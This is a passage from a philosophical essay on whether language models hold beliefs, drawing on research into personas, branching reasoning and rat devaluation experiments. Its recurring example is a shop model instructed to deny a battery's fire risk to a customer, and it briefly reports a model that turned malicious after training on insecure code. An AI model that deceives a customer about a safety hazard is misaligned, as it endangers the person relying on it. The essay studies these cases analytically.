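- Networks of the same design can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells the network which of these its numbers encode.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.
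- The software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers on different occasions.

The point about "bat" is the easiest to answer. A token has the same code in every context only at the start of the computation, before attention adds information from the surrounding text. A model can therefore be in different internal states when it writes about a bat in a cave and a bat in a pavilion, and this difference can explain why it mentions wings in the first case and wickets in the second. That looks much like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. The point about network design is not decisive either, since nerve cells send the same kind of electrical pulse whether the signal comes from the eye or the ear.

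A deeper argument for denying that language models have beliefs is that nothing inside a model seems to determine that its words mean what ours do. A community could have a language with the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, and give the same replies.

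One answer is that facts outside a model can determine what its words mean. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model likewise gets its words from a community that already uses them meaningfully. If so, the two identical models would mean different things by their words because they learned from different communities.

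Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of this picture, but insist that a speaker who borrows a word must intend to use it as others do. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. So the dispute is again about whether any state of a model counts as an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's two premises don't settle that, and their case against such states relies heavily on the early stages of the computation. Giving models cameras would not answer their argument, because the software turns images into numbers too. Input beyond text therefore weakens this argument less than it weakens the argument from form.

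If they are right, we need to explain why chatbots are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we give the output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, we assume that "bats" means the animals, because the reply is only relevant on that reading. We can learn something true this way, as we could from a trail an ant had accidentally left in the sand, but we would be wrong to think that anyone had told us it.

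### Debunking arguments

Most people who talk to a chatbot are inclined to think that it knows and wants things. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as a reasonable starting point that further evidence could overturn. We wouldn't need to meet a longtime pen pal to conclude that he has a mind. They then examine two ways skeptics try to undermine the same conclusion about chatbots.

One way to argue that language models lack beliefs is to show that their abilities break down when a task changes slightly. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers. Likewise, a model with some ability should succeed across tasks that need only that ability. If it fails on some of them, we should doubt that the ability explains its successes on the others. Bender and Koller cite an early example. BERT, a 2018 model,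 did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated one piece of the originals. It had been relying on particular words that gave the answers away.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures are evidence, but note that they can have other causes. Models used to be bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so this was more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Some models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. They gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's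 mother, even when researchers had changed the story so that the mother died instead.

Whether language models have beliefs depends partly on how much like us a system must be to have them. People typically feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we make this discomfort part of the definition of belief, a model that doesn't feel it has no beliefs. If we require only that a system choose its behaviour to suit the situation, a chess computer has beliefs. So whether a given failure counts against a model having beliefs depends on how we define belief.

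A more careful skeptic says that models do well on problems close to their training examples and badly on unfamiliar ones. Millière and Buckner note that models don't simply look up stored replies, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Both still take the worry about unfamiliar problems seriously, and recommend testing models on new material and examining how they arrive at their answers. The skeptic has to make this kind of argument separately for each model and each subject. The failures of a model from 2018 or 2023 are little evidence about its successors, though a new model can have its own weaknesses.

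The other way is to point to a model's causal history. One version holds that a model writes assertions because it learned to predict tokens from a vast amount of text in which people assert things, so we need not suppose that it believes them. This works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from belief and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both claims.

Explanations at different levels often don't compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by the firing of her neurons or by her thirst, and most people accept both. Training a model on prediction also doesn't rule out other abilities. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…", it helps to be able to draw the conclusion. The explanation "it predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so it doesn't help us predict what the model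 will write next. It is more useful to suppose that a model can work out what other people believe, because we can then predict how it will do on new tasks about other people's beliefs and test whether we are right.

They think the debunker has a good argument in one kind of case, when a model reports feelings. People have written a great deal about their own feelings, so a model trained on this writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. The same reasoning applies to what a model says about its own beliefs. Human writing is full of phrases like "I am firmly convinced", so a chatbot's use of one is, on its own, weak evidence that it has the belief. The belief is harder to explain away if the model also plans, calculates and gives advice as though the thing were true.

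In another version of the argument, a model's causal history rules out beliefs altogether. For example, a skeptic might say that understanding requires having taken part in conversations, or that belief requires a body.

Cappelen and Dever call arguments that start from something a model doesn't have "games of lacks". We can answer them by denying that the model lacks the thing or by denying that belief requires it. Grzankowski and colleagues give the second answer to the objection that models have no bodies, because cognitive scientists disagree about whether even consciousness requires one. Newer systems don't automatically escape the version of the argument that appeals to a model's history, because every trained system has a history that differs from ours.

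Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither way of debunking is decisive, and that we may cautiously ascribe to models mental states with modest requirements. For example, if a model has internal states that meet Fodor's conditions for belief, they suggest calling these "F-beliefs". An F-belief might lack the emotional texture and self-awareness of human belief, but they think it would still be a genuine mental state. A skeptic who thinks ordinary belief requires more could accept that models have F-beliefs and still deny that they have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

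### Lies and bullshit

If models have no beliefs, they can't lie by the traditional definition. Yet chatbots say false things in a confident tone, and some philosophers think "bullshit" is a better word for this than "lying".

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar cares about the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the nation's divinely guided founders. He is trying to make the audience see him as a patriot, not to mislead them about history, and some of what he says may well be true.

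In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to chatbots. They call speech produced without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speech also meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, because their designers built them to write convincing text and not to report the truth. They think a chatbot's output may also be hard bullshit if we can credit it with intentions. They object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations", since this suggests that it is trying to perceive something and failing.

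One objection to the thesis that chatbots bullshit is that only something that could care about the truth can be indifferent to it. Soft bullshit avoids this objection by requiring only a lack of concern for the truth, but then a random sentence generator produces bullshit too, and the word becomes a much weaker criticism. Another objection is that chatbots may not be indifferent. Raters reward accurate answers, and when researchers altered the activations that seem to encode truth, a model's answers got worse. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT does aim at truth. The thesis also gives skeptics about belief less support than it might seem to, because Frankfurt's bullshitter has beliefs but doesn't consult them.

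### The battery case

The skeptics agree that the shop's model did not lie to the customer, but for different reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that its output asserts nothing, so it did not even tell her that the battery cannot catch fire, and its reply fails the first of Fallis's conditions as well as the second. Shanahan would consider "lie" a poor fit for a chatbot that can only continue the conversation, though he allows that we can speak more freely if we describe the chatbot as playing a role. The word would fit better if the model had searched a register of product recalls, found a report of fires and then told the customer that there was no danger.

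"Bullshit" describes the model's reply to the customer better than it describes the model's output in general. Under the owner's instruction, the model would presumably deny that the battery can catch fire whether or not it can. In the neutral conversation, its answer depends on what people have written about such batteries, and so indirectly on the facts. Even the reply to the customer may not be bullshit. If the model avoids mentioning fires that it would otherwise bring up, or gives a new excuse each time the customer raises a fact, then it is responding to the truth in order to hide it, as a liar would.

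None of this makes the customer safer or the owner less responsible. The customer reads the reply as if a competent shop assistant had written it, and comes away with a false belief about a battery that can catch fire. If the owner knows about the risk, the owner has lied to her. If the owner just wanted to sell batteries and never bothered to find out, the owner is the one bullshitting her.

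## Who would hold the belief: the weights, the conversation or the character

A woman tells a chatbot that her sister has moved to Lisbon. For the rest of the conversation, the chatbot suggests flights to Lisbon and presents that would travel well. The same chatbot is talking to thousands of other people, and it could not tell any of them where the sister lives. Does the chatbot believe that she lives in Lisbon? Interpretationists, representationalists and dispositionalists each have a test for belief, but to apply it they must first decide whose behaviour, internal states or dispositions to examine.

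With people this is seldom a problem, because one body usually comes with one memory and one character. In language models these come apart, and philosophers have considered several candidates for the believer:

- **The weights.** Every conversation with the same model uses the same ones.
- **A running copy.** This is a particular set of machines with the model loaded.
- **An instance.** This is the model at work on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing.
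- **A thread.** This is the whole chain of processing behind one conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through.
- **A persona.** A character such as the helpful assistant can turn up in many conversations.

### Chalmers's case for the thread

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he holds that whatever we are talking to must process our messages, produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. It must also have coherent beliefs and desires, and these must be the ones it appears to have.

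The weights meet these standards poorly. They are only numbers until a machine uses them, and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. They also stay the same throughout a conversation, so they can't come to believe anything about the sister.

A running copy of a model is a physical thing, but a company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. The copy that read about Lisbon may therefore not produce the next reply. Each machine also works on many people's conversations at once.

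An instance avoids these problems because the conversation defines it. But some services send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length, so one conversation can involve two instances without the user noticing. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. In the definition that Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the previous one's conversation as its own context. Each has something like a memory of what came before. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which two people with separate memories share one body.

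*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an online essay, repeats Chalmers's argument that something can be real even if it is scattered over several data centres. An Amazon shopping cart exists on machines around the world, and we don't doubt that it holds the items we put in it.

### Does anything last through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that chatbots create an illusion of someone who is present throughout a conversation. Each step is processed separately, and he argues that only the transcript connects them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each with full notes from the one before.

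*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the next doctor has a different brain and a different past. A doctor comparable to a language model would have the same brain and history of experience as her predecessor, and it isn't obvious that she would be a new person. But this reply doesn't help when the company switches to a different model.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that much more than the transcript connects the steps, at least within one model. Attention lets the model use activations it computed earlier, which contain more information than the words. For example, before Claude writes a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", it activates a rhyme word such as "rabbit", which is not yet in the transcript. If the conversation moves to another machine running the same model, that machine recomputes almost identical activations from the transcript. A different model would compute its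 own, and might activate "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models produces a different mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character we talk to emerges from the exchange, as the user and the model each anticipate the other, rather than existing inside any model. The character can therefore survive a change of model. They think it plausibly has a mind because we need to ascribe beliefs and desires to it to predict how the conversation will go. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, is different because the castaway's own mind explains everything in their conversations.

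This is partly the old dispute between interpretationists and representationalists. An interpretationist has reason to count one believer if the replies stay consistent after the switch, while a representationalist has reason to count two, since none of the first model's internal states reach the second. The difference hardly matters for the sister's move, which both models can read about in the transcript, but it does matter for anything the first model had worked out without writing down.

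Congdon doubts that there are lasting threads. He expects that two companies' models could take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent reply, so coherent text doesn't show that one thing wrote it. He proposes that threads, if they exist, do so only at the scale of a token. But ascribing beliefs to something that lasts for one token would be of little use, because we ascribe beliefs to predict what someone will do next.

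### Characters that recur

Beckmann and Butlin think that two further candidates, both based on personas, deserve as much attention as the instance. Their evidence begins with a model that Jan Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure computer code, which unexpectedly began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later work traced this to a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can push the activations in that direction to make a model malicious, or away from it to suppress the malice.

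Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. A few directions accounted for most of the differences between roles. In one model, four directions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70% of the variation, though in another it took 19. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like librarian, which are close to the helpful assistant, to roles like demon. Lu and colleagues also wrote a conversation that gradually led a model to claim it was conscious. Its activations drifted away from the assistant end of this direction, and when the researchers held them near that end, the model stopped making the claim.

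Beckmann and Butlin then tested how a character carries over from one reply to the next. In a conversation of this kind, they kept the text the same and edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies, moving them slightly towards the assistant. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. This is a preliminary result from a single model, but it suggests that the character partly depends on something the transcript does not contain.

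On the first of the persona views, each stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active has its own believer. If the assistant is replaced by another character halfway through, the believer changes too. One objection is that a person can change personality and still be the same person. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his brain, but we still think of him as one man. The new persona can also draw on everything the old one worked out, just as Gage could remember his life before the accident.

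On the second view, a persona is the same believer in every conversation where it appears. Suppose a user grows attached to a character, loses her account, and then gets the same model to produce the same character again. She might well feel that she had got it back, but it would remember nothing about her, which is a difficulty for this view.

The second view in particular needs personas to have real boundaries, because if characters blend into one another, any count of them is arbitrary. Beckmann and Butlin find reasonable evidence that models settle into the assistant persona and resist leaving it, and some evidence of the same for the malicious persona, but the research is at an early stage and much of it uses small models.

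It is also unclear whether belief changes with persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction a model uses to mark statements as true or false can depend on the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that when a model convincingly plays a historical figure, its internal marking of truth stays largely the same, while a malicious persona brings broader changes. So a model can take on a role without a new believer appearing, though this leaves open whether personas are more than pretence.

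### One case, several lines of reasoning

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran an experiment to compare the weights with the instance. They described a case to a model, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and asked it to reason about how likely the disease was. They did this five times for each case. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the model wrote five different lines of reasoning. After each one, they asked five separate times for a probability. The cases were 30 patients, 30 games in which players have to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and 30 social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

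If the weights and the description of the case alone determined the model's judgment, it would not matter which line of reasoning came first. To measure how much it does matter, Smolin and Wilder used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between lines of reasoning / total variance for the same case

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a model reasons about one patient in one of two ways, equally often. After the first, half its answers are 10% and half are 30%. After the second, half are 30% and half are 50%. The overall mean is 30, and the squared distances from it are 400, 0, 0 and 400, so the total variance is 200. The two lines of reasoning have means of 20 and 40, each 10 away from 30, so the variance between them is 100. The intraclass correlation is the variance between them divided by the total variance, 100/200 = 0.5. It would be 1 if each line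 of reasoning always led to its own fixed answer, and 0 if both led to the same mix of answers.

Smolin and Wilder found values of about 0.5. Every branch used the same weights, so the differences in the model's confidence between branches came from the reasoning in each conversation. This is some evidence that the instance holds the belief.

But the measure covers only disagreement about a single case, so this doesn't mean that the instance contributes half of the belief. A model that always gave one patient a probability between 9% and 11% and another between 79% and 81% could also have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, even though its judgment of each patient hardly varied. The other half of the disagreement may not be noise, because the model reasoned again before giving each probability.

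In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions after each line of reasoning, some about how likely something was and some about what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. They used the answers to one kind of question to predict the answers to the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same line of reasoning, but answers from a different branch usually still had some predictive value. They take this to suggest that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. However, these instances had also read the same description, so a different model might have agreed with them too.

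### One unstable believer or two that disagree

Suppose a model ends one conversation confident that a patient is ill and ends another doubting it. If the weights are the believer, one believer holds both opinions and is unstable. If the believer is a running copy, whether anyone is inconsistent depends on whether the company sent both conversations to the same machine, which is hard to take seriously. If the believer is an instance or a thread, there are two believers, and they disagree as two doctors might. Only a contradiction within one conversation would then count as inconsistency, and on the first persona view even that could involve two believers if the persona changed in between.

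If a recurring persona is the believer, both opinions again belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin compare the persona's conversations to branches that grow from the same point, and think disagreement between branches is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. This is a good defence if the two conversations contained different evidence. But we would not much trust a doctor who formed a new opinion each time she read the same file, so the defence is weaker for Smolin and Wilder's branches, which started from the same evidence and diverged by chance.

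We could explain away any contradiction by assigning each side to a different believer, so we should only separate believers when doing so improves our predictions. With Smolin and Wilder's method, researchers could infer a degree of belief from a model's answers in one conversation and check how well it predicts the model's answers elsewhere. If it predicts them equally well under other instructions and in other characters, that favours the weights as the believer. If it works only within the same conversation, that favours the instance. If it works wherever the model speaks as the assistant but fails once the malicious persona takes over, that favours personas. To choose between the instance and the thread, researchers could switch models halfway through a conversation and ask about something the first model had concluded but not written down.

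The holder might well differ from one belief to another. A model's belief that Paris is in France would probably persist in nearly every conversation, and its belief about the sister in only one. We could then reasonably ascribe the first to the model and the second to the instance.

### The battery case

The model says in the neutral conversation that the battery can catch fire, but it tells the customer in the shop that it cannot. If the weights hold the belief, the neutral answer counts directly against the sales answer, as a witness's earlier statement counts against her later one.

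If the believer is an instance or a thread, the one that spoke to the customer never gave the neutral answer. That answer is more like the testimony of a colleague who took the same training course. We can infer from it what the shop's instance probably learned about batteries, but not whether that instance still believes this after reading the owner's instruction.

If the believer is a recurring persona, the answer depends on whether the shop assistant is a separate persona. It is more likely a role that the helpful assistant plays, in which case the same believer spoke in both conversations. But the owner spoke to it in only one of them, and it may have believed what the owner said.

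So the neutral answer alone can't show that the model lied to the customer. A tester could get better evidence by copying the shop conversation just before the customer's question and asking something else in each copy, such as which items in the stockroom are fire hazards. The copies share the weights, the owner's instruction and the conversation so far, so this is as close as possible to asking one believer two questions at the same moment. If nearly all the copies list the battery, the denial conflicts with what that instance believed when the customer asked. If only half of them do, the instance probably had no settled belief for the denial to contradict.

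## How belief is tested in animals, and what carries over

Psychologists who study rats and pigeons can't ask them what they believe, so they look for evidence of belief in what the animals do. A language model will talk about its beliefs, but it learned to talk from people who have beliefs, so it might say the same things without having any. Tests that don't rely on what the subject says may therefore be useful for models too.

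### Acting on a belief and a desire

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing, as a buzzing phone makes people reach into a pocket. We can't tell which by watching the rat press. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria. An act meets the belief criterion if it depends on what the animal has learned about the link between the act and its outcome, and the desire criterion if it depends on the outcome's current value to the animal. They held that we should explain an act by beliefs and desires only if it meets both.

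To test the belief criterion, experimenters break the link between the action and the food without changing the food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food, then gets the same food whether or not it presses. Rats then press less. To test the desire criterion, experimenters keep the link but make the food less attractive, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

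Bennett (1991) stresses in *How to read minds in behavior* that we have to work out an animal's beliefs and desires together, as we do with people. But when an experimenter has changed only the value of the food and predicted the result, an observer can't easily defend a claim about a rat's beliefs by revising her view of its desires.

### The devaluation experiments

Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment that devalued food by making rats ill in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*:

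1. **Training.** Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** One group ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Another group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second.
3. **Test.** The rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came. The first group pressed less than the second.

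The test has to take place without pellets, because otherwise a rat could learn during the test that pressing now produced something nasty. These rats had never pressed the lever and got a pellet they disliked. To press less, they had to combine what they had learned in training, that the lever brings pellets, with what they had learned since, that the pellets are bad. If the lever had merely triggered pressing, they would have pressed as before.

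Balleine and colleagues ran a more complicated version with 16 thirsty rats, which had to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after their single session with sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. Before the injections, the two groups had performed the second action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In a 30-minute test the next day, without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed it much less than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. But both groups performed the first action equally often.

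A second experiment helps explain why. Rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness did cut back on the first action. Apparently a rat can know that an action leads to sugar and still keep doing it, because it has not yet found out that it now dislikes sugar. A failed test can therefore mean either that the action does not come from a belief and a desire or that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, as Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accept in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*.

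They also describe behaviour that fails the test more clearly. A pigeon learns that a light comes before food, and starts to peck at the light. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The pecking dies away, food follows the light again, and the pecking returns. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it pecked because it believed pecking brought food, getting food by holding back should have taught it to hold back. Instead, getting food started it pecking again.

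### From action to habit

In the classic finding, rats with moderate training press less once the food is bad, but rats with extensive training press as often as rats whose food is still good, because their pressing has become a habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reproduces this in a computer simulation. The simulated learners trained for either 40 or 240 trials, and habits appeared only after about 170. That number depends on the program's settings and is not a measurement of rats.

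Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's lever pressing turns into habit because the rat comes to press at a steady rate, not because of the amount of training itself. A rat that presses steadily no longer experiences what happens when it presses less, so it loses track of the link between pressing and food. On this account, the same act can come from a belief at first and from habit later.

The shift to habit is hard to produce reliably. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, report that in many studies even extensive training did not make actions habitual. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just been drinking it. Five attempts to create habits in people by overtraining also failed. *The evaluation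 of devaluation* suggests that when people do seem to act from habit, the experimenters may not have made the reward unattractive enough.

According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an animal could pass a devaluation test by storing only a summary of what usually follows each action, without storing the steps in between. Such a summary is arguably already a simple belief about the action, but passing the test doesn't show that the animal understands how the action works.

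### Simpler explanations

Similar doubts arise about richer abilities, such as keeping track of what others believe. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to apes and recorded where they looked. In one film, a man sees a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While he is away, the figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off. When the man returned to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the figure, as if they expected him to act on a false belief.

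Heyes objected that the colours and movements in the film might have guided the apes' eyes without any thought about the man's beliefs. In a later experiment, Kano and colleagues gave apes a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, some apes found that they could see through it, and others found that they couldn't. All of them then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the person to search in the wrong place. Both groups watched the same film, so cues on the screen can't explain the difference.

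Heyes's objection follows a rule known as Morgan's canon. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should not explain an animal's act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony first did it by accident, though the finished trick looked like understanding.

The canon is a useful warning, but it doesn't define which faculties are lower, and a simple explanation can be false. It is especially hard to apply to language models, because it's not obvious whether predicting text after training on trillions of words is a lower process than believing something. The barrier experiment suggests a better approach: find a situation where the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

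### Does belief require language?

Donald Davidson, whose account of interpretation came up earlier, thought that no experiment of this kind could show that an animal has beliefs. His argument in *Rational Animals* (1982) is roughly:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It can have the concept of belief only if it has language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

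Davidson supports the first step with the example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find none. He thinks being surprised requires noticing that what one believed differs from how things are, and so requires the idea that a belief can be false. For the second step, he suggests that we get this idea by communicating with others about a world we share. He admits he does not know how to show that this is the only way to get it.

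The first step is also open to doubt. To be surprised, a creature needs an expectation that turns out wrong, but it is not clear why it also needs a thought about that expectation. The rats in the devaluation experiments acted on information that could be mistaken, and changed what they did when the value of the outcome changed. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* argues that animals can have reasons for action within particular contexts, which it calls "islands of practical rationality". A creature can make mistakes in such a context even if it can't use what it knows there to reason about anything else.

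Language models are almost the reverse of Hurley's animals. They can discuss the concept of belief, but that alone doesn't show that what they say guides what they do. Davidson's argument doesn't settle whether they have beliefs either, because he claimed only that belief requires language.

### A devaluation test for a language model

Researchers can apply psychologists' methods for studying animals to machines without adopting all of their assumptions. In a 2019 article, the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina asked researchers to use rich psychological terms with care when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. But in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against overlooking abilities that models do have. A model may have an ability but fail a test of it for an unrelated reason, and a method that humans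 wouldn't use may still be a real way of solving a problem.

Patrick Butlin gives a reason to think that some machines could pass tests like Heyes and Dickinson's. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the results of their actions, can be agents in a minimal sense. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to plan can act for reasons.

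In a devaluation test for a tool-using model, an agent could prepare files for a client with two tools, K7 and M2. The agent learns by using them that K7 makes spreadsheets and M2 makes slides. The client is happy with either. She then writes that her computer can no longer open spreadsheets, but doesn't mention the tools. The agent gets more jobs, but each tool now returns only "queued", so the agent can't see what the tool has made. If the agent switches to M2, its choice depends on both what it learned about the tools and what the client can now use. In a control run, the client instead writes that she can't open sound files, which gives the agent no reason to switch.

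Researchers can score the result with an index that *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* uses for rats:

index = (V − D) / (V + D)

Here V is the number of times the agent uses the tool whose product is still useful, and D the number of times it uses the other. If it uses M2 45 times and K7 5 times, the index is 40/50 = 0.8. Equal use gives 0. To test the belief criterion, the researchers could send the client a spreadsheet with every job, whichever tool the agent used. An agent that had been using K7 to provide spreadsheets should then stop using it.

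This test may be easy for an agent that can still read the record of its earlier jobs. It is harder if the agent learned about the tools through further training and is tested in a new conversation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run a test that could use such training. They would train identical copies of an agent with rewards, some briefly and some at length, make one outcome worthless, and then test the copies without feedback to see whether long training produces habits.

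### What researchers have found so far

The closest experiments change the agent's goal instead of the value of an outcome. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took agents that were partway through tasks in simulated households, science laboratories and online shops. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the agents they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop.

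This is weaker evidence of habit than it looks, because someone who finds a job half done may reasonably guess what the job was and finish it. The household results fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its surroundings suggested an obvious next step, but in only 28.9% when there was still a choice to make.

In a second, more telling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on recorded examples of successful work. They then changed only the task, so that the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that its task was to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This resembles a rat that presses for food it no longer wants. Dickinson's explanation may also apply. In training, the recorded action always suited the task,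 so the models never saw the same surroundings call for a different action.

Beliefs and desires don't explain such actions, even when the model describes its goal correctly. But the finding is about particular actions after particular training, and doesn't show that these models never act on beliefs. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* notes that people also carry on with goals that have stopped making sense.

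### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a rat, a language model may have been trained on descriptions of devaluation experiments and their results. Schulz and Scheuber use an earlier study to show how much this can matter. In that study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber gave the same texts to three models from other companies and asked what a person who had read them would score. The models predicted the direction and size of both changes. We therefore can't tell from the original scores whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or was continuing the text as one would expect.

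The test with K7 and M2 partly avoids this problem. A model could learn from books that it is pointless to make files nobody can open, but not that K7 makes spreadsheets. Using general knowledge from books doesn't count against having beliefs, since people do it too. The problem is worse for a test of habit, because a model might reproduce the pattern described in textbooks. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained agent with a "told copy", an untrained copy that only reads an account of the training. If both behave the same way, the description alone could explain the result. A difference is informative only if the told copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

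Rats and people share ancestors and much of their brain structure, so when a rat passes a test, we can reasonably suppose that the process behind its behaviour resembles ours. Models share neither with us, so we can't draw the same inference when they pass. This may not matter to interpretationists, but representationalists will want to look inside a model. If researchers could find a direct pathway from a cue to a response, they could switch it off and see whether the model became sensitive to value again.

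Finally, lithium chloride makes sugar unpleasant to a rat regardless of what the experimenter wants. In the test with K7, the client decides what is useful, so the test may show only that the agent follows her wishes. The test is better evidence of what the agent believes about the tools than of any desire of its own.

### The battery case

Devaluation could help settle whether the heat warning in the shop's storage guide is about fire or about the battery's lifespan. We could leave the owner's instruction in place and change what the reader cares about. If the reader will use the battery once and recycle it the next day, its lifespan hardly matters. The risk of fire hardly matters if the reader needs the battery to last for years but keeps it in a sealed steel bunker where a fire could do no harm.

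If the model drops the warning for the reader who cares only about fire and keeps it for the reader who cares only about lifespan, the warning was about lifespan. If it does the opposite, the warning was about fire, and the model is acting on the information that it denied to the customer. If it warns both readers, it may have both reasons, or it may just write such warnings out of habit. We could then ask it to write for a reader who cares about neither. If it still includes the warning, we can't infer anything from the warning about what the model believes.

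## Facts learned in training and facts given in the prompt

The woman whose sister moved to Lisbon told her chatbot something it could not have learned in training. The chatbot learned in training that Lisbon has an airport, so it draws on both sources when it suggests a flight. Researchers call information stored in the weights during training parametric information, and information in the current text in-context information. The two usually work together, but they conflict in the battery shop because the owner's instruction contradicts what the model learned about batteries.

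### Standing and occurrent belief

Philosophers call a belief standing, or dispositional, if a person has it whether or not she is thinking about it. Someone who is asleep, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. The belief becomes occurrent when she thinks of it, perhaps because someone asks her where Paris is. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar division in language models. The weights would hold a model's dispositional representations, and the activations that a prompt produces would be its occurrent ones.

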